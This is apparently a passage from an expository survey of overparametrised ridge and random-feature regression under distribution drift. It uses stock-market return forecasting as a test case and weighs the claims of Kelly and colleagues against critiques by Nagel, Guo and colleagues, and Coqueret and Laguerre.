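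An analyst who does not know J can use an upper bound on the error, 2B + (h + 1)²Q/2 + V/h. If J is zero, the best long window is proportional to the cube root of V/Q, as before. Since Q grows with the square of the drift, the best window is a quarter as long when the drift is eight times as fast. In a simulation, the best window fell from 128 periods to 32 as the drift per period rose from 0.002 to 0.016, as expected.

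The direction of the drift matters as much as its speed. In another simulation, with a penalty of 0.03, one coefficient drifted at the same rate in two settings. Performance was measured by R², defined as one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the zero predictor's. When the coefficient's feature had variance 1, lengthening the window from 16 to 256 periods reduced R² from 0.57 to −2.37. When the feature had variance 0.004, the same change raised R² from 0.60 to 0.67, because the penalty filtered out most of the drift.

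The rule assumes that the matrix of average feature products, X'X/n, is the same for every window. That is impossible for windows with fewer observations than features, because each added observation covers a new direction. For the minimum-norm solution, a longer window can raise the error even without drift, by bringing n closer to the interpolation threshold.

The choice of window matters less when the penalty is large enough. The same paper forecasts daily returns of 17 US industries from 129 predictors. With a fixed penalty of 1, the average R² is −0.09 for a 16-month window and 0.34 for the full history. With a tuned penalty of 100 or 10,000, the corresponding values are 0.35 and 0.36. Values near 0.35 are implausibly high for real forecasts of daily returns, so some predictors probably contain same-day information, but the comparison between penalties is still useful.

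Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, also choose the type of model. They bound the excess risk, up to constants, by the sum of three terms: the error of the best model in the class, an estimation error that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the window gets longer, and the largest distance between today's distribution and any in the window. A flexible model needs a long window to control its estimation error, so it has to use older data.

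In their illustration, the true curve is a line plus a wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η each period. Ignoring constants, the error bound is γ² + η^(1/2) for a linear model with its best window and η^(2/5) for a flexible kernel model. The flexible model is preferable only if η is small compared with γ⁵, so halving γ lowers this threshold by a factor of 32. As η grows, the linear model's best window shrinks as η^(−1/2). This is slower than under the cube-root rule, because the drift term in this bound is proportional to the size of the drift, while the one in the ridge formula is proportional to its square.

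Drift also makes validation less reliable, because a model that did well on data from ten years ago may not do well next month. Capponi and colleagues therefore compare candidate models in pairs and choose a separate validation window for each pair. They lengthen the window to reduce noise, but stop when the result differs from those of shorter windows by more than noise can explain. The candidates can differ in penalty, training window and model type. The procedure provably does nearly as well as the best candidate, apart from an error that depends on how much relevant validation data exist.

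On monthly returns of the 17 industries from 1990 to 2016, the procedure achieved an R² of 0.049, 14% higher than the best fixed validation window. Its lead was clearest in the 1990 recession, when its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the longer ones. In the 2001 and 2008 recessions it was only slightly ahead of the best long window (0.125 against 0.117, and 0.041 against 0.039). Three recessions are too few to show how reliable this advantage is. The procedure also needs some validation data from after a change, so it can't help with the first forecasts after an abrupt break.

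### Guarding against many shifts at once

An analyst may have no data from the new distribution, or may need one model for many populations. Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller (2025), in *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient*, propose a correction for both cases that uses only the old data. The analyst starts with any fitted model, runs a ridge regression of its residuals on the features, and adds the two sets of predictions.

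The bias of a predicted average in a new population equals the training average of w(x) times the model's error, where w(x) is the density ratio. If w(x) is a linear combination of the features, a model whose errors are uncorrelated with every feature has no bias. The ridge step pushes these correlations towards zero, so it protects against all shifts of this kind at once, provided their density ratios are not too extreme. In large samples, the resulting averages also have the smallest variance an unbiased method can achieve.

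Bruns-Smith and colleagues applied the method to income in retirement, using the 2018 American Community Survey. They estimated what average income would be at each age from 65 to 89 if the mix of education, race and marital status stayed the same. With ordinary kernel ridge regression, estimated income fell by $11,000 over that range. The boosted estimate was considerably flatter, which agrees better with an economic model of pension and social security income. In simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer too rarely, while the boosted intervals contained it close to 95% of the time with 300 observations.

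The guarantee covers averages and similar summaries, such as mean income at a given age, but not the squared error of individual predictions, which boosting can increase. If the initial model is a ridge fit with the same penalty, the extra step raises the kept fraction in each direction from s/(s + λ) to 1 − [λ/(s + λ)]², or from one half to three-quarters where s = λ. The step therefore acts much like a smaller penalty, and after a rise in the weak variances it would enlarge the coefficients that cause the damage. If the initial model interpolates, all residuals are zero and the step changes nothing. How to choose the penalty for the ridge step is unresolved, and Bruns-Smith and colleagues say the method needs further work on tuning before it is fully practical.

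## A test case: forecasting the stock market with thousands of features

Stock-market forecasting combines several difficulties from the earlier sections. The signal is weak, each fit may use few observations, and the relationship between predictors and returns may change. Economists disagree about whether a minimum-norm fit learns anything under these conditions, and about whether its failures come from changes in that relationship or from too little data.

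### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues forecast the return of the US stock market one month ahead. They start from 15 predictors: the previous month's return and 14 financial and economic series that Goyal and Welch compiled, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the Treasury bill rate. From these they generate up to 12,000 random Fourier features. Each month they fit the model to the latest 12 months, forecast the next return and take a position in the market equal to the forecast, so a negative forecast means a bet against the market. With 12,000 features, c is 1,000. The data cover 1926 to 2020, and the results are averages over 1,000 draws of the random features.

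Goyal and Welch concluded in 2008 that such predictors would not have helped an investor time the market. They judged forecasts by R², the proportional reduction in squared error relative to a simple benchmark. Kelly and colleagues rely mainly on the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return, net of the interest on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of that net return.

Their model with 12,000 features and a penalty of 1,000 has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.47. The paper's table of results gives this figure as the Sharpe ratio of the strategy itself, although the introduction describes it as an improvement over holding the market. Guo and colleagues calculate that the market's ratio over nearly the same years is 0.51.

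The evidence of a gain is the strategy's information ratio of 0.31. This ratio is the average return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained return. An investor who had known the best mix of market and strategy in advance could have reached a Sharpe ratio of about √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60.

This model's R² is slightly positive, at 0.6%. Most of the other models have a negative R², but they can still make money if the only problem with their forecasts is that they are too large. The explicit penalty matters little at this size. Nagel reproduced the ridgeless version and found an information ratio of 0.30.

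### When shrinkage raises the Sharpe ratio

If market returns average zero, as Kelly and colleagues assume in their theory, the strategy's expected return is the covariance between predictions and outcomes. Call it a, and let v be the variance of the predictions. For normal features with equal variances,

Sharpe ratio = a/√[(σ² + ‖β₀‖²)v + a²].

Halving every prediction halves a and divides v by four, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. Low volatility alone is therefore no advantage, since any investor can get it by taking smaller positions. Shrinkage raises the Sharpe ratio only if it removes proportionally more noise than signal from the predictions. A ridge penalty can do this because it shrinks the noisiest directions most.

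The values below come from the formula, assuming that the coefficients do not change and using Kelly and colleagues' calibration of ‖β‖² = 0.2 and σ² = 1. The best penalty is again cσ²/‖β‖², which in this setting both minimises squared error and maximises the Sharpe ratio.

| c = p/n | Penalty λ | Expected return | Volatility of return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.182 | 3.50 | 0.05 |
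| 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.027 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.15 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Near the interpolation threshold, the penalty cuts the expected return by 85% but the volatility by 95%, which nearly triples the Sharpe ratio. At c = 10, the penalty barely changes the Sharpe ratio. The training inputs then vary by more similar amounts in all the directions they span, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients along those directions almost equally and does little more than reduce the size of the position.

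Very large penalties do not hurt the Sharpe ratio either. At c = 2, it stays at about 0.11 as λ rises from 10 towards infinity, even though the positions shrink towards zero. Kelly and colleagues point out that an investor who cared only about expected return would prefer no penalty.

### How drift changes the expected return

Coqueret and Laguerre add regression shift to this theory. For independent features with equal variances, they prove that the strategy's expected return approaches

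η⟨β, β₀⟩,

where η is again the share of the old coefficients that the average solution keeps (1/c for the minimum-norm solution with c above 1). The expected return is thus proportional to the alignment of the old and new coefficients. It is zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. A larger penalty lowers η, so it reduces the average profit when the alignment is positive and the average loss when it is negative.

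The trading strategy has a positive expected return at any alignment above zero. In the earlier example with c = 2, unit-length coefficients and σ² = 0.25, the minimum-norm solution needs an alignment above 0.75 to beat the zero predictor on squared error. A model can therefore forecast returns less accurately than the zero predictor and still help an investor decide when to hold stocks.

That value may be small, however. With a weak signal, a² is negligible in the denominator of the Sharpe ratio, so halving the alignment roughly halves the ratio. Coqueret and Laguerre find that drift reduces performance proportionally more when the signal is weak or the model is overparametrised. This is discouraging for forecasting stock returns, since economic predictors usually explain less than 5% of the monthly variance in returns.

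To show that the relationship does change, they regress returns on the predictors over rolling 15-year windows and search the estimated coefficients for breaks. The clearest break is in December 1982, and there are others in November 1963 and January 2002. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months. The estimates would drift slowly up and down even if the true coefficients never changed, and a search for breaks could pick up this drift.

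### Six periods of fifteen years

Coqueret and Laguerre then repeat the market-timing exercise with 600 random features and 12-month windows, so c is 50. They split the data into 15-year periods, a plausible horizon for an investor, and vary the constant h, which sets how alike two months must be for the model to treat them as similar. With h = 2 and a mild penalty of 0.01, the average monthly return is 7.24% in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. An investor at the end of 1974 who looked back over the previous 15 years would probably have chosen h = 1 and hoped for about 5% a month, but would have earned less than 1% a month over the next 15 years.

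The percentages mean little because they depend on the size of the positions. An investor who held a tenth of each position would have a tenth of the volatility and the same Sharpe ratio. This weakens Coqueret and Laguerre's objection that a return of 3% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 implies an annual volatility above 100%, which few investors could bear. Their more serious objection is that 0.3, the highest ratio they find for the full sample, is below the 0.44 that an earlier study reports for the market itself.

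In a further exercise, they choose h for each period based on its performance in the previous period. They also run the strategy on the 15 original predictors without random features. The table shows average monthly returns in per cent.

| Period | 15 predictors, λ = 0.01 | 15 predictors, λ = 100 | 600 random features, λ = 0.01 | 600 random features, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 19.22 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 2.82 |
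| 1945–1959 | 4.97 | 15.28 | 23.45 | 18.92 |
| 1960–1974 | −15.40 | 2.92 | −6.78 | 2.31 |
| 1975–1989 | −49.32 | −0.35 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 1990–2004 | 3.63 | 7.86 | 4.37 | 3.60 |
| 2005–2019 | 21.01 | 10.38 | 12.11 | 6.33 |
| Full sample | −5.87 | 6.40 | 6.51 | 5.75 |

For the 15 original predictors, the penalty turns an average loss of 5.87% into a gain of 6.40%. Noise alone could explain this improvement, so it does not show that the penalty protects against drift. With 15 features and 12 observations, c is 1.25, close to the interpolation threshold. For equal-variance features, the absorbed noise would be σ²/(1.25 − 1), or four times the noise variance, even without drift.

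Kelly and colleagues ran the same 15 predictors without a penalty and found an R² of about −9,800% and a worst monthly loss of 98 standard deviations. The Sharpe ratio was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a penalty of 1,000, it rose to 0.46, almost the same as with 12,000 features.

Such extreme months also make the average very imprecise. The six periods in the first column of the table average −2.65%, while the full sample averages −5.87%, so the full sample probably includes a few months with enormous losses outside those periods.

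With 600 random features, the penalty has much less effect on the full-sample return, but it reduces the differences between periods. It turns the loss of 1960–1974 into a small gain and lowers the returns of the best periods. The heavily penalised model with 15 predictors has a full-sample average return between those of the two versions with 600 features.

### A simulated market without drift

To gauge how much of the disappointing performance comes from drift, Coqueret and Laguerre simulate a market in which the coefficients do not change. They take the coefficients that the model estimates each month, multiply them by that month's features and treat the result as the market's return. These simulated returns have a low average and low volatility, which the researchers attribute to the minimum norm of the estimated coefficients, so they shift and rescale the returns to match the mean and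 standard deviation of the actual market's. The strategy then earns much more than it does on real data, especially at small values of h.

The comparison removes noise as well as drift, so the features completely determine the simulated returns. Without noise, these returns are less volatile than the market's until they are stretched to match its standard deviation. The stretching makes up for the missing noise by enlarging the signal. If predictors explained 2% of the variance of monthly returns, the predictable part would have about a seventh of the market's standard deviation, and stretching it to the full standard deviation would make it about seven times as large.

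The gap between real and simulated profits therefore combines the effects of drift and ordinary noise, and noise could easily have the larger effect. A simulation that isolated drift would keep the coefficients constant but add enough noise to make the predictable share of the variance realistic.

### Forecasts that follow recent returns

Nagel offers an explanation that does not involve drift. A ridgeless forecast gives more weight to training returns from months that resemble the current one. Most of the 15 predictors move slowly, so within a single year the most similar month is usually the latest one. The forecast is then high after good recent months and low after bad ones, which is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months differ from the current one, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

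With a long training window, the same method could sensibly learn from history by finding months from decades ago that resembled the present and averaging the returns that followed them. A 12-month window contains no such months, and similarity mostly measures how recent a month is.

To test this explanation, Nagel builds a simple rule without any random features:

forecast = (0.05/V) · (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + r₁₂)/78.

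r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ the return 11 months earlier, and V the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. The factor 0.05 only sets the size of the positions. This rule has an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the ridgeless model with 12,000 features. (The 0.26 is lower than the 0.30 above because Nagel does not divide returns by their recent volatility, and that division can itself create slight predictability.) Once the simple rule's returns are accounted for, the ridgeless model's unexplained return falls by about two-thirds and is no longer statistically significant.

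The same mechanism could explain the model's behaviour before recessions. Kelly and colleagues observe that the strategy cut its position ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample, and interpret this as something the model learned. Nagel replies that the predictors tend to become more volatile at such times, which shrinks the weights regardless of the training returns.

It could also explain part of the difference between 15-year periods. If the strategy takes larger positions when predictors are calm, its average return will depend on how calm the period was as well as how good the forecasts were.

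### Reversed returns and scrambled predictors

If the model learned from its training data that momentum was profitable, it should stop following momentum when momentum loses money. Nagel creates such a market by adding an artificial shock with a standard deviation of 10% to each month's return and subtracting a fifth of the shock from each of the next two months' returns, so that high returns tend to precede low ones. The ridgeless model still puts positive weights on recent returns. Its information ratio falls to −0.19, while the simple momentum rule's falls to −0.43.

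The ridgeless model's loss is only marginally significant, with a t-statistic of −1.8, but the positive weights are the main finding. They come from the predictors alone, so changing the returns can hardly affect them. (The previous month's return is itself one of the 15 predictors, which gives it a small indirect influence.)

A second experiment keeps the returns and scrambles the predictors. For each predictor, Nagel estimates how strongly one month's value depends on the last. He then randomly flips the sign of the part of each month's value that this estimate doesn't predict, and rebuilds the series. The new predictors are as persistent as the old ones and volatile at the same times, but they no longer show whether, for example, interest rates rose or fell. The information ratio falls only from 0.26 to 0.23, though it should have dropped sharply if the model had used that information.

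The scrambled predictors still carry information in their volatility, which could help to forecast returns. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the model benefits from this information, but it makes it unlikely that the direction in which the predictors move contributes much.

Nagel's calculation of how much can be learned from 12 observations supports the same conclusion. It assumes independent features of equal variance, with the signal spread evenly over them. The minimum-norm solution then keeps a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients, which is one-thousandth for 12 observations and 12,000 features. At a realistic noise level, it could reach an annual Sharpe ratio of at most about 0.02. Without noise, the limit would be about 0.10, still well below what Kelly and colleagues report.

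The assumption of equal variances makes this calculation pessimistic. Random features built from 15 slow-moving series are highly correlated, and Kelly and colleagues note that the covariance matrix is nearly degenerate. As the section on benign overfitting showed, a minimum-norm fit can learn a signal that lies in a few high-variance directions much faster than one spread over thousands. The calculation still rules out the more surprising reading of the original result, that the model learned a complex function from 12 months of data.

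### The average return of the past year

Guo and colleagues propose an even simpler equivalent, the average return over the training window. Their argument starts from the formula for the best penalty, cσ²/‖β‖². If no feature has any predictive value, ‖β‖² is zero and the best penalty is infinite. In a model with an unpenalised intercept, an infinite penalty leaves only the intercept, which equals that average.

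Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, and Guo and colleagues show that this matters because neither the returns nor the features average zero. A predictor such as the dividend-price ratio is nearly constant within a year, so it can act as an intercept. Subtracting each feature's average over the training window prevents this. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for 1931–2020 with 12,000 random features.

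| Model | No penalty | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With intercept | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No intercept, features as they are | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| No intercept, averages subtracted from features | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A strategy that follows the historical average alone has a Sharpe ratio of 0.43. When the ridgeless model includes an intercept, its strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.86 with those of the historical-average strategy, and no statistically significant return remains after adjusting for them. From 1975 onwards, both strategies have Sharpe ratios of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

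These results also suggest why a heavy penalty helped the model with the 15 original predictors. Those predictors have averages far from zero and change little within a year, so the training inputs extend much further in the direction of their averages than in any other. A ridge penalty shrinks the fit only slightly in that direction and heavily in the others. Guo and colleagues find that at λ = 1,000 and without an intercept, the strategy with 15 predictors has a correlation of 0.98 with the historical-average strategy. When the predictors' averages are subtracted, its Sharpe ratio is −0.18. The 6.40% a month that Coqueret and Laguerre report for λ = 100 is therefore probably the return from following the market's average return over the past year.

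The historical average explains the results less fully in the original specification with random features. Without an intercept, the correlation between the ridgeless and historical-average strategies is only 0.38. The t-statistic of the ridgeless strategy's remaining return is 1.88, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Nagel's rule, which also adjusts for volatility, may describe the strategy better in this case.

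Guo and colleagues also report that cross-validation chose the largest available penalty, one billion, in 48% of months, which they take as a sign that the features are worthless. But their procedure scores each penalty by its error in a single month, so it would often choose a penalty at one end of the range even if the features had some value.

Their randomisation test is more convincing. It replaces the predictors in each training window with a block from another period, chosen at random, but leaves the returns in place. The Sharpe ratio is 0.43 with the real predictors, and the average with the misplaced ones is also 0.43.

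### Comparison with a forecast of zero

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, asks how much signal a random-feature model needs before it beats a forecast of zero. The amount depends on the penalty, and below a certain penalty the model may be unable to beat zero however strong the signal is relative to the noise. Drift raises the signal the model needs. If the signal weakens after training, the resulting distortion of the model's relative error grows with the number of random features. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, by contrast, had found that additional features help under covariate shift.

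A linear model with equal-variance features shows how a minimum penalty can arise. Suppose that c = 2, the old and new coefficients have length 1, and there is no noise. The risk formula for regression shift then implies that the minimum-norm solution beats the zero predictor only if the alignment exceeds 0.5. At an alignment of 0.25, it does worse than the zero predictor because its predictions are too large for the weakened relationship. A ridge fit at that alignment beats the zero predictor once λ is above about 2.2. Noise would raise this minimum λ.

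Laguerre proposes estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of stock returns, then setting the penalty high enough to allow for a later fall in that ratio. He reports that portfolios built this way substantially outperform a strategy that bets on short-term reversals.

Setting most coefficients to zero is another way to restrain a large model. Laguerre reports that Shen and Xiu (2025) found that this does not work for weak signals. The lasso, which zeroes coefficients by penalising their absolute values, could not extract such a signal. Ridge regression could, but only with a penalty that stayed well above zero.

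### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In 2025, Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud answered several critics in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity*. Nagel describes parts of the reply, as do Guo and colleagues.

Kelly and Malamud say that volatility-timed momentum is an unfair benchmark because nobody had proposed it before Nagel, who derived it by studying what their model does. This is a reasonable point about investment practice, since an investor in 1930 could not have known that the rule would work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model learned nothing from its training returns, because that claim is about where the weights come from. Guo and colleagues add that their own benchmark, the historical average, had long been in common use.

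Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test, using artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones. The strategy no longer worked, which suggests that the real predictors contain useful information. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so they could not produce the volatility timing on which the strategy depends. His sign-flipping experiment keeps the changes in volatility, and the strategy still works. Together, the two tests suggest that the useful information is about when the predictors are volatile. Whether using it counts as learning depends partly on the definition, but the model did not infer from past returns that volatility was a reason to hold less stock.

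They argue that the missing intercept hardly matters because the average monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues respond that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and these average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

Researchers also disagree about how to average over random draws. Buncic (2025) found that performance no longer improves with the number of features if one averages the forecasts from many draws and then evaluates the average. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. They are right, so Buncic's comparison does not cleanly separate simple models from complex ones. At 12,000 features the averaging method makes little difference, because the forecasts barely differ between draws.

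### Drift or too little data

Poor returns alone do not show that the model failed because the data changed. Under the formula η⟨β, β₀⟩, the expected return is close to zero if the old and new coefficients are unrelated, which is a failure under change. It is also close to zero if the predictors never had any value, so that β is zero, or if there are so few training data that the solution keeps almost none of β.

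Drift is unlikely to be the main cause, because the market-timing study refits its model from scratch every month on the latest 12 months of data. An abrupt break in the relationship can therefore distort the forecasts for about a year, and even six breaks would affect only about 72 of roughly 1,080 monthly forecasts. Drift could do more damage only if the relationship changed substantially within most years. A difference in performance between 1975–1989 and 2005–2019 is not evidence of such changes, because no model trained in one period makes forecasts in the other. Coqueret and Laguerre carry only the choice of h from one period to the next.

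The experiments with altered data favour the other explanation. If the model had learned a real relationship that later drifted, scrambling or misplacing the predictors should have worsened performance by removing whatever part of that relationship still held. Performance hardly changed in either test.

The market does seem to have changed, though. Nagel finds that almost all the gains of the ridgeless strategy and of the simple momentum rule came before the 1970s, and Guo and colleagues find that following the past year's average return no longer beats holding the market after 1975. This is a regression shift in the link between past and future returns. It hurt the ridgeless strategy because its weights happened to match the old pattern, and the model could not detect either the pattern or its end from 12 months of data.

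A longer training window would give a model more data to learn from, but more of the data would be outdated. Nagel reports that with windows of 60 or 120 months, the forecasts still amount to volatility-timed momentum. Guo and colleagues also trained a model on all data since 1930 and tested it on 1975–2020, where it earned no significant return beyond its exposure to the market. Drift is a plausible explanation for that result, because most of the training data are decades old, but predictors that never had any value would give the same result.
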